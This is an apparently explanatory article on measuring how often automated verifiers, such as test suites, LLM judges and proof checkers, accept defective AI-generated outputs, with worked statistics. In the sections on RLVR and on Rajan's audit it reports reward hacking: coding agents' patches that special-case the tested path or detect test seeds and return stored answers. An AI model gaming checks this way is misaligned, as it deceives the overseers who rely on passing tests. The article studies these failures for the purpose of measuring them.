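# False-accept rates of automated verifiers for AI-generated outputs

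## What an automated gate does and how its errors are counted

An automated verifier accepts or rejects an AI system's output without a person looking at it. Software teams and AI laboratories rely on verifiers because AI models produce more code, answers and proofs than people can read. Verifiers sometimes reject correct outputs and accept defective ones. A defective output that is accepted is a false accept, and the share of defective outputs that the verifier accepts is its false-accept rate.

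Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives a bug report and writes a patch. A server applies the patch and runs the project's tests. If every test passes, the server merges the patch into the main code; otherwise the patch goes back to the agent. The agent is the generator, the test suite is the verifier, and the suite plus the rule "merge if everything passes" is the gate. If the patch fixes the case in the bug report but the patched code crashes on an empty file, the server still merges it when no test uses an empty file, and users get the crash.

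Some teams already work much like this. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team of three engineers, later seven, that merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes) in five months. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests. Human review is optional, the agents often merge their own work, and the repository has "minimal blocking merge gates". Lopopolo justifies this by arguing that mistakes there are easy to correct, while waiting holds up a lot of work. He does not report how many defective changes were merged.

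A gate can also include rules besides its verifier. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that labels each proposed change as high or low risk. Low-risk changes merge without human review. Two fixed rules override the model. A change that touches 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need human review.

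The main kinds of verifier check different things. A test suite runs a program and compares its behaviour with the expected results. An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. A reward model is trained to score outputs. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to decide whether an output is correct or good. Their error rates differ widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a comparison on a mathematics benchmark in which a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and an LLM verifier accepted a third of them.

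### Four outcomes and three rates

Counting a gate's errors requires a second, more trusted judgement of each output, called the oracle, which might be careful human review or a much larger test suite. Someone has to choose what the oracle treats as correct. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a right answer reached through flawed steps. Accepting it is an error if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer wanted only the answer.

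Suppose the coding agent writes 1,000 patches, the oracle finds 300 of them defective, and the gate misjudges 10% of the defective patches and 10% of the rest.

| | Correct | Defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | 630 | 30 (false accepts) | 660 |
| Gate rejects | 70 (false rejects) | 270 | 340 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The false-accept rate, P(accept | defective), is the share of defective patches that the gate accepts, which here is 30 of 300, or 10%. The false-reject rate, P(reject | correct), is the share of correct patches that it rejects, which is 70 of 700, also 10%. The outgoing defect rate, P(defective | accept), is the share of accepted patches that are defective, which is 30 of 660, or 4.5%.

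The false-accept rate and the outgoing defect rate are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the 30 bad patches that the check accepted, and differ only in the denominator. The false-accept rate is the share of bad patches that the check accepts, while the outgoing defect rate is the share of patches reaching users that are bad.

Vercel publishes figures similar to a false-accept rate and an outgoing defect rate, but for risk labels instead of correctness. Its model labels 92% of security changes as high risk, so 8% get the low-risk label. That 8% is a share of the dangerous changes, like a false-accept rate. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and Vercel puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 0.6%. This revert rate is a share of the accepted changes, as an outgoing defect rate is, but it leaves out defects that nobody noticed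 or that somebody fixed later without undoing the merge.

Youden's J is 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate. Youden proposed it in 1950 for medical tests. In the table, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. A perfect check has a J of 1. A check with a J of 0 accepts correct and defective outputs at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information. A check with a negative J accepts defective outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

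### From the error rates to what users receive

The outgoing defect rate depends on a third quantity besides the two error rates, namely how much of the generator's work is defective to begin with. Write d for that share, f for the false-accept rate and r for the false-reject rate. Of all outputs, a fraction d × f is defective and passes. A fraction (1 − d) × (1 − r) is correct and passes. These two groups make up everything the gate accepts, so

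outgoing defect rate = d × f / [d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − r)]

With d = 0.3 and both error rates at 0.1, the defective share of accepted patches is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or the 4.5% shown in the table. On a harder batch of tasks, where 800 of the 1,000 patches are defective, the same gate accepts 80 of the 800 defective patches and 180 of the 200 correct ones, so 80 of the 260 patches it merges (31%) are defective. The share rises even though the gate still rejects nine in ten defective patches.

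*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same formula for AI verifiers, written in terms of precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses odds, which are easier to work out in one's head. It multiplies the odds that an output is correct before the check by the ratio of the true-accept rate to the false-accept rate. Here that ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so odds of 700 to 300 become 21 to 1 after the gate, and odds of 200 to 800 become 2.25 to 1.

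Running the calculation backwards gives the highest false-accept rate that meets a target. Suppose at most 1% of merged patches may be defective, and the false-reject rate stays at 10%. If 30% of the submitted patches are defective, the check can pass at most about 2.1% of the defective ones. If 80% are defective, it can pass at most about 0.23% of them. It therefore makes little sense to set a single acceptable false-accept rate for all generators and kinds of task.

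Doctors have long known about this effect. Linn and Grunau (2006), in *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, work through one test for coronary disease in three groups of patients. The test detects 60% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not, so J is about 0.51 in all three groups. A positive result is right 98% of the time where 90% of patients have the disease, 87% where half have it, and 26% where 5% have it.

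J also weights the two errors equally. A check with a false-accept rate of 2% and a false-reject rate of 18% has a J of 0.8, and so does a check with the two rates swapped. But on the batch with 800 defective patches, 9% of the patches the first check accepts are defective, compared with 42% for the second. Anyone who cares mainly about what the gate accepts needs both rates, not just J.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, suggest measuring what a check adds to a particular generator by its "verifier gain", the precision after filtering minus the generator's own accuracy. In the worked example, the gain is about 25 percentage points for the easier batch (from 70% correct to 95.5%) and 49 points for the harder one (from 20% to 69%). The gate helps more with the harder batch, but about 31% of the outputs it accepts there are still wrong, compared with 4.5%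 in the easier batch, so they are less fit to use without review.

All of this assumes that f and r stay fixed while d changes, but in practice the three tend to change together. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports tests of 15 verifier models on answers from 15 generator models. Correct answers from stronger generators were somewhat easier to recognise, but their wrong answers were much harder to catch because the reasoning around the mistake was coherent. A false-accept rate measured on a weak model's mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a strong model. Han concludes that the rate has to be measured on the generator's own errors.

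### Checks that give a score

Reward models and many LLM judges return a number, and the gate accepts whatever reaches a threshold. Such a check has a pair of error rates for each possible threshold. Suppose a judge scores patches from 0 to 10, with these results on the harder batch:

| Lowest accepted score | Correct patches that pass | Defective patches that pass | J | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
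| 5 | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 47% |
| 7 | 80% | 8% | 0.72 | 29% |
| 9 | 50% | 1% | 0.49 | 7% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-accept rate on the horizontal axis and the share of correct outputs that pass on the vertical axis. Radar engineers devised it in the Second World War. The curve for a useless check follows the diagonal from bottom left to top right, while the curve for a good check bends towards the top left. At any point, J is the height of the curve above the diagonal. Picking the threshold where J is greatest is a standard method in medicine, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains. In the table, this method selects a threshold of 7. A threshold of 9 cuts the outgoing defect rate to a quarter of that at 7 but rejects half of the correct patches.

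Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUROC. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines this in the usual way, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one, with a tie counting half. Random scores give 0.5. The AUROC is useful for comparing two judges, but a gate runs at one point of the curve, usually near the left edge, and the area is a poor guide to performance at that point. The AUROC also doesn't depend on d, so a large share of the outputs a gate accepts can be defective even when its judge has an excellent AUROC.

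### The same error under other names

In most machine-learning papers on verifiers, "positive" means that the verifier accepted the output. A false accept is then a false positive, and the false positive rate in Lu and colleagues' paper is the false-accept rate. But the convention reverses when a check is meant to find faults. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models that look for invented citations, a false positive is a valid citation that the model flagged, which is a false reject.

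Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) also count a found bug as the positive in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer. Their "recall" is the share of real bugs that the reviewer catches, so a missed bug is the false accept. Their "precision" is the share of the reviewer's comments that are right, so it covers only code the reviewer commented on. They deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. That trade-off may suit a person reading the comments, but someone who wanted to merge every change that drew no comment would need to know the recall.

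Even the term "false positive rate" can refer to a rate with the wrong denominator. Linn and Grunau write it in lowercase for the share of healthy people whom the test flags, and in capitals for the share of flagged people who are healthy. For a gate, the first corresponds to the false-accept rate and the second to the outgoing defect rate.

Consumer's risk, a term from quality control, is related to the false-accept rate but not the same. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines it as the probability of accepting a whole batch whose defect level is unacceptably high. In metrology, the science of measurement, the term applies to single items. *Risk calculations for conformity assessment in practice* (Allard, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) defines a "specific" consumer's risk as the probability that a given accepted item is out of specification. The paper's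 "global" risk is, by its formula, the share of all items that are both defective and accepted, though it sounds like a false-accept rate. For the table of 1,000 patches, the global risk would be 30 in 1,000, or 3%, a third figure from the same 30 mistakes. Checking the denominator is a quick way to tell which rate a paper reports.

### Three uses, with growing pressure on the check

In the simplest case, a gate filters single outputs. The generator makes one attempt, the gate accepts or rejects it, and the verdict does not affect what the generator writes. The formula above then applies directly.

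A system can also make many attempts at one task and use the verifier to choose among them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, from ranking, which takes the best of the set. Either way, each further attempt is another chance for a defective output to get through. Suppose the agent solves a task 20% of the time, and the check has the same 10% error rates as before. With one attempt, the system submits a defective patch with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. If the agent may try up to ten times and the system submits the first patch that passes, that probability rises to 29% by Iyengar's formula. The probability of submitting a correct patch also rises, from 18% to 66%, but it can't exceed 69%, the check's precision on that task, however many attempts are allowed. Under ranking, the result depends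 on which outputs score highest, and average error rates can be a bad guide to those.

Automated gates are used most heavily in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the generator writes several responses to a prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. If the verifier's errors are random, the average reward of correct responses exceeds that of defective ones by exactly J, so a noisier check gives a weaker signal. Gupta and Joshi point out that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false accepts. A false accept is exploitable if the generator can learn to reproduce its cause, such as a certain opening phrase. Training can then fill the generator's output with it, and the false-accept rate measured beforehand no longer applies. Trębacz and colleagues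 therefore keep the check they train against separate from the reviewer they ship. The training check can raise many false alarms as long as it catches as many mistakes as possible, but the shipped reviewer has to keep the trust of the people who read its comments.

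## Labelling a sample and estimating the false-accept rate

To measure a gate's false-accept rate, a team collects outputs from the generator, records the gate's verdict on each, and has an oracle label each one correct or defective. The rate is easy to calculate from these labels, but it depends heavily on how the team defines a defect and which outputs the oracle labels.

### What counts as a defect

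Many coding tasks come with a reference solution, so the simplest rule is to call a patch defective if it behaves differently from the reference. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much this rule can overcount defects. The audit used 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) from the SWE-smith project. The project's developers had kept these trajectories because their patches passed the tasks' tests, and had then trained a coding model on them.

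Rajan took one trajectory per task from 12 code repositories, leaving out patches identical to the reference. For each task, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on several inputs. The model also marked which inputs the bug report describes. Running the scripts on both the reference and the agent's patch gave a usable comparison for 873 patches.

| Rule for calling a passing patch defective | Patches | Share of 873 |
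|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

For the last row, Claude Opus 5.5 read the 169 cases and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included the order and formatting of results. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent had followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. One wrong fix had a special case for the exact path that the test checks. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

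A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the 169 cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and called another 32 patches wrong. So 6.4% of the 873 patches are wrong fixes according to both reviews, and 10.5% according to at least one. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.58, a moderate value. All the reviewers were models from one family, so they may share errors that a person would not make.

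Rajan gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.4% to 8.7% for the 6.9% estimate, which accounts only for chance in which patches were sampled. The 10.5% estimate lies outside that interval, so the choice of reviewer adds more uncertainty here than the sample size does.

Another approach is to derive tests from the task's instructions. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent list the requirements in the instructions and write tests for those that a passing attempt might break. A test counts against the attempt only if the reference solution passes it, the attempt fails it, and a second agent confirms that the instructions require the behaviour. If the instructions only hint at the behaviour, the fault can count against the task instead. By this rule, 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks were defective.

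On one of those benchmarks, DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues found 43.5% of passing attempts defective, while Rajan found 0.9%, or 12 of 1,344. The models and attempts differed, but the rule for counting an attempt as defective probably explains most of the gap. Rajan's scripts flagged 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) for differing from the reference on something the instructions state, so stopping there would have given a rate close to that of Yao and colleagues. Two model reviewers both marked 47 of the 542 as wrong. A strict final review confirmed 12 of those, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

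A team therefore needs to write down its rule, including what to do with unclear cases, before anyone starts labelling. For a gate that merges code, one sensible rule is to ask whether a maintainer who knew about the difference would refuse the patch.

Even with a clear rule, labellers make mistakes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that a judge's measured error rates then describe its agreement with the labellers, which can differ from its agreement with the truth. The effect on a false-accept rate can be large. In the earlier table of 1,000 patches, 700 are correct and 300 are defective, and the gate passes 30 of the defective ones, so the true false-accept rate is 10%. If the labellers catch every defective patch but also call 5% of the correct ones defective, they add 35 patches to the defective group. The gate passes about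 90% of those 35 because they are in fact correct, which raises the measured false-accept rate to about 61 in 335, or 18%. If only 100 of the 1,000 patches were defective, the same labellers would produce a measured rate of 35%.

Rechecking every patch that the gate passed and the labeller called defective, about 61 in the example, removes most of this error. Labellers should also work without seeing the gate's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the judge's verdict on its labelling form and lists this as a weakness because it draws people towards the same answer. Labels biased towards the gate's verdicts make both of the gate's error rates look too low.

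### Which outputs to label

All 873 of Rajan's patches had passed their tests, so the 6.9% (60 patches) is an outgoing defect rate, the share of accepted patches that were defective. To convert it into a false-accept rate, we would need to know how many defective patches the tests rejected. If they had rejected 60, the false-accept rate would be 60 in 120, or 50%. If they had rejected 5,940, it would be 60 in 6,000, or 1%.

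Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Men have a biopsy only if their PSA level is above a threshold, so doctors know little about how many men below it have cancer. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias.

Labelling a few rejected outputs helps only if the analysis accounts for the sampling. Suppose a team labels all 660 accepted patches from the table and 34 of the 340 rejected ones, and finds 30 defective patches among the accepted and 27 among the rejected. Pooling them gives a false-accept rate of 30 in 57, or 53%, more than five times the true rate. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that in medicine, when people who test positive are more likely to have their diagnosis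 checked, ignoring those who weren't checked overstates a test's sensitivity and understates its specificity. For a gate whose accepted outputs get most of the labels, the equivalent mistake makes the false-reject rate look too low and the false-accept rate too high.

The remedy is to weight each group by its real size. The team labelled one in ten rejected patches, so each of the 27 defective ones stands for ten, and the estimate becomes 30 / (30 + 270), or 10%. In general, if the gate accepts A outputs and rejects R, and random samples show that a share a of the accepted outputs and a share b of the rejected ones are defective, then

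false-accept rate = A × a / (A × a + R × b)

Choi and colleagues use the same weighting with finer groups, based on how confident a model said it was in each answer. The stated confidence has to separate answers with different error rates, but it doesn't have to be accurate, because random sampling within each group and the weighting keep the estimate unbiased. The estimate's precision also depends on how the labels are divided among the groups. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels. Labelling in proportion to group size cut that to 2.46 points, because most answers fell into a few groups.

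The best possible split, known as Neyman allocation, gives more labels to groups that are large or have an even mix of right and wrong answers. A similar calculation for the false-accept rate gives a more uneven split. For the patches in the table, the estimate depends mainly on counting the rare defective patches among the accepted ones, so about nine in ten labels should go to accepted patches. With 200 labels, the standard error is then about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for an equal split.

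A small sample of accepted outputs can still mislead. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations in which the corrections performed poorly when there were few false negatives, meaning sick people whom the test had cleared. These are the equivalent of a gate's false accepts. If a team labels all the rejected patches in the table but only 66 of the accepted ones, it should expect to find about three false accepts. It could easily find one or six instead, which would give an estimated false-accept rate of 3.6% or 18%.

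The defective outputs should come from the generator that the gate will check. Defects made by damaging correct outputs need no labelling, but they can be easier to catch. In *HALLMARK*, two models checking for invented citations missed 6% to 13% of those made by altering other entries, and 27% to 28% of those written by a language model. Planted defects have other uses in testing a gate, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it passes the generator's real mistakes.

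### How many labels it takes

Suppose a random sample contains m defective outputs and the gate passes x of them. The estimated false-accept rate is x / m. If the outputs are independent of each other, x follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the estimate is √(f(1 − f) / m), where f is the true rate. The usual shortcut for a 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, fails for a good gate. If x is zero, the interval has no width at all, as if the team had proved that the gate never errs. Wilson's interval avoids this. With p = x / m and z = 1.96, it runs between

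[p + z²/2m ± z √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

If the gate passes 3 of 30 defective outputs, the estimated false-accept rate is 10%, with an interval of 3.5% to 25.6%. If it passes 30 of 300, the estimate is the same, but the interval is 7.1% to 13.9%. A sample of 30 defective outputs is too small to distinguish a good gate from a bad one.

When the gate rejects all m defective outputs, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the false-accept rate f. The probability of rejecting all m is (1 − f)^m. The limit is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%, since a higher rate would make zero false accepts too unlikely. Taking logarithms, m × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the limit is about 3 / m. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

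If a gate passes none of 300 defective outputs, the team can be 95% confident that its false-accept rate is below about 1%. To find 300 defective outputs, the team has to label about 3,000 outputs if one in ten is defective, or about 15,000 if one in fifty is. Sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately reduces the labelling only modestly. With one output in ten defective and a false-reject rate of 10%, the team would still have to label about 2,400 accepted outputs and find no defects to support the same bound.

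The rule also gives the number of labels needed to show that a gate meets the previous section's limits for a 1% outgoing defect rate. When 30% of submitted patches are defective, the false-accept rate must be below 2.1%, and showing that it is takes at least 140 defective patches, or about 470 labels. When 80% are defective, the rate must be below 0.23%, and showing that takes about 1,320 defective patches, or 1,650 labels. These figures assume that the gate accepts none of the defective patches in the sample. A single false accept raises the number needed by more than half.

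A count of zero false accepts is also only as reliable as the search for defects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule of three but tells readers to check first how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for harm. If the oracle is a slightly larger test suite with the same gaps as the gate, the team will find no false accepts however many outputs it labels.

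All these formulas assume that outputs are independent, but several outputs for one task are not. If ten patches for one task crash on an empty file and no test uses an empty file, the suite will pass all ten, and a team that counts ten false accepts has found only one gap in the suite. Similarly, ten rejected patches with the same obvious bug show only that the suite catches that bug.

Yao and colleagues found that attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason, so they tried a cheaper version of their method on three benchmarks. They audited at most three attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the other attempts. Together with some tests written in advance, this caught 72% of the attempts that auditing every attempt separately had rejected, but it also rejected many that the full audit had accepted.

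A standard formula from survey statistics adjusts for such repeats. If each task has k defective outputs and the gate's verdicts on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, m outputs carry as much information as m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with a correlation of 0.5, 300 defective outputs, ten from each of 30 tasks, are equivalent to about 55 independent outputs. If the gate rejects them all, the upper limit on its false-accept rate is 5.5% instead of 1%. The correlation can't be estimated when the gate has made no errors, so the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of outputs, which gives a limit of 3 in 30, or 10%. For a fixed number of labels, it is therefore better to take one output from each of many tasks, as Rajan did.

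### Recovering accuracy from a pass rate

Once a team knows a judge's two error rates, it can use them to interpret the judge's verdicts on unlabelled outputs. Suppose an LLM judge passes 60% of a new batch. Some passed outputs are defective and some rejected ones are correct, so the true share of correct outputs could be higher or lower than 60%.

Write θ for the true share of correct outputs and p for the pass rate, with f and r again the false-accept and false-reject rates. The judge passes a fraction 1 − r of the correct outputs and a fraction f of the defective ones, so

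p = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)f = f + θ(1 − f − r)

The last bracket is Youden's J. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Papers that apply it to LLM judges usually write it in terms of sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of defective outputs that it rejects. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, f is 0.2, r is 0.1 and J is 0.7. If the judge passes 60% of outputs, then (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 57.1%, of all outputs are correct. The outgoing defect rate is (1 − θ) × f / p, which is 0.429 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 14.3%.

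The raw pass rate can be too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it overstates accuracy when θ is below f / (f + r), which is 67% for this judge, and understates it when θ is above that point. Raw pass rates therefore understate the difference between a generator whose accuracy is below 67% and one whose accuracy is above it.

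The correction can also give a negative accuracy if the pass rate is below the estimated false-accept rate. This happens easily when an error rate is estimated from only a few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applies the correction to the rate at which models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

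When a judge misses most defects, its rejection rate can fall far below the true defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a live system that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If such a judge rejects 10% of outputs and never rejects a correct one, about 50% of the outputs are defective. The paper offers this only as a rough illustration, because it measured misses per kind of fault, not per output. If the judge rejects nothing, its verdicts can't put a limit on the defect rate without human labels.

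### Why a weak judge gives wide intervals

As true accuracy rises from 0 to 100%, the judge's pass rate rises only from f to 1 − r, a range of width J. The correction rescales that range to the full 0 to 100%, which also divides any error in the pass rate by J. A one-point error in the pass rate therefore becomes an error of about 1.4 points in accuracy when J is 0.7, and five points when J is 0.2.

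Errors in f and r also count. Suppose the team has n verdicts on unlabelled outputs, and has estimated f from m₀ defective outputs and r from m₁ correct ones. A small change in f moves the estimated accuracy by (1 − θ) / J times as much, and a small change in r moves it by θ / J times as much. Squaring these factors and adding up the three binomial variances gives the formula that Lee and colleagues use:

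variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

The whole sum is divided by J squared, so halving J quadruples the variance if the sampling error stays the same. Collecting more verdicts from the judge shrinks only the first term. The other two terms depend on human labels and in practice make up most of the variance.

If the judge with a J of 0.7 gives 10,000 verdicts and humans label 200 randomly chosen outputs, the corrected accuracy of 57.1% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.0 percentage points. Ignoring the judge and counting how many of the 200 labelled outputs were correct would give a margin of 6.9 points, so the 10,000 verdicts don't make the estimate more precise.

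Using a judge often fails to reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues compared labelling with and without a judge for 56 judge-model pairs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 pairs, even on the generous assumption that its verdicts were free and the team could obtain as many correct and incorrect examples as it wanted. On a harder benchmark with images, the judge didn't help in any pair. A judge's agreement with the answer key was a poor predictor of whether it would help. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the key almost as often.

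Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did so on an easier benchmark. Their simulations still give teams that use a judge a good reason to correct its pass rate. With a J of 0.6, 95% intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. Intervals around the corrected pass rate contained it about 95% of the time.

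When outputs come in groups, a team can get an interval by resampling instead of using the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same point. The analysis redraws whole papers at random 10,000 times, which keeps related comments together. Each time, it also redraws the model's sensitivity and specificity and recalculates the corrected figure. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a coding gate, the team would redraw whole tasks. The method only works if the original sample contains some false accepts, because redrawing a sample with none can only give more samples with none.

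### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the pass rate without estimating f and r separately. The team labels a random sample of the generator's outputs and calculates the judge's pass rate on that sample minus the true share of correct outputs. It then subtracts this difference from the judge's pass rate on the remaining outputs. If the judge passes 120 of 200 labelled outputs and people find 114 of the 200 correct, the judge's pass rate is 3 percentage points too high. A pass rate of 60% on the remaining outputs is then corrected to 57%.

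A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, to control how much the estimate relies on the judge:

accuracy = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − pass rate on the labelled sample)

This is ordinary PPI when λ is 1, and it doesn't use the judge's labels when λ is 0. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance, and that λ is close to 0 when the judge provides little information.

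*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. Its formulas give the following 95% margins for 10,000 verdicts and 200 random labels, when 57.1% of outputs are correct. The weaker judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.6.

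| Method | Margin with J = 0.7 | Margin with J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.0 points | ±34 points |
| PPI | ±5.3 points | ±8.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±6.7 points |

With the better judge, PPI++ uses 200 human labels to get the precision that would otherwise take about 390. With the weaker judge, PPI++ is barely better than ignoring the judge, and the Rogan-Gladen result is useless. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in real votes from Chatbot Arena, where they had only 40 to 50 labels for each pair of models. Their 90% intervals for accuracy were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

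One advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that it assumes only that f and r are the same in the labelled sample as in the rest of the outputs, whereas PPI assumes that the mix of correct and defective outputs is the same. Suppose the team labelled outputs from an easier batch, in which 80% were correct. The judge with a J of 0.7 would pass 76% of them, so PPI would add 4 points to any later pass rate and turn 60% into 64%. Rogan-Gladen would still give the right answer, 57.1%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that varied the accuracy of the labelled sample from 25% to 75% while the true figure stayed at 50%. A team can therefore collect extra defective outputs to measure f and still use the labels in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

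Both methods estimate accuracy. Neither replaces the labelled defective outputs that a team needs to estimate the false-accept rate itself.

### Labels from a different generator

Rogan-Gladen needs only f and r, which can be measured once and reused for every new generator if the judge's error rates stay the same. They may not, because stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot, as the previous section explained.

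If a team takes f and r from an old generator and applies them to a new one, the error in the estimated accuracy is

[(1 − θ) × (new f − old f) − θ × (new r − old r)] / old J

Suppose the old false-accept rate is 0.2 and the old false-reject rate is 0.1. The new generator is correct 80% of the time, but the judge now passes 40% of its defective outputs, while still rejecting 10% of its correct ones. The judge therefore passes 80% of all outputs, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 85.7%. The estimated defect rate among passed outputs is 3.6%, when the true rate is 10%. The accuracy estimate is off by less than 6 points, but the defect estimate misses almost two thirds of the defects that reach users.

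Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw pass rates put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that clearly excluded the true difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

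The judge's errors can differ in this way between kinds of input as well as between generators. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an AI-text detector with a threshold meant to flag 1% of human writing. Among web pages the study counted as human-written, the detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. According to the paper, these figures are somewhat too high because any AI text on the pages counts as a mistake.

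A team that switches to PPI++ still can't safely reuse old labels and has to label some of the new generator's outputs. Fiedler shows that if the labels come from a different generator, the only weight that can correct for the difference in accuracy is λ = 1/J. With that weight, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula and is just as sensitive to a change in f or r. Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each generator and reporting the difference with a confidence interval, as a warning sign and not as proof that sharing a correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put one of them 9 points behind the other.

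## Choosing a check that runs the output: tests, agent graders and proof checkers

Running a program against tests or checking every step of a formal proof seems to give stronger evidence than asking a model to judge the output. Both kinds of check still accept defective outputs, mostly because the tests or the formal statement leave out part of what the user wanted.

### How a wrong patch passes its tests

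Much of the published evidence on tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened. Each task comes from a pull request that fixed an issue. The agent reads the issue and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The grader runs the test files from the original pull request. At least one test that failed on the old code must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

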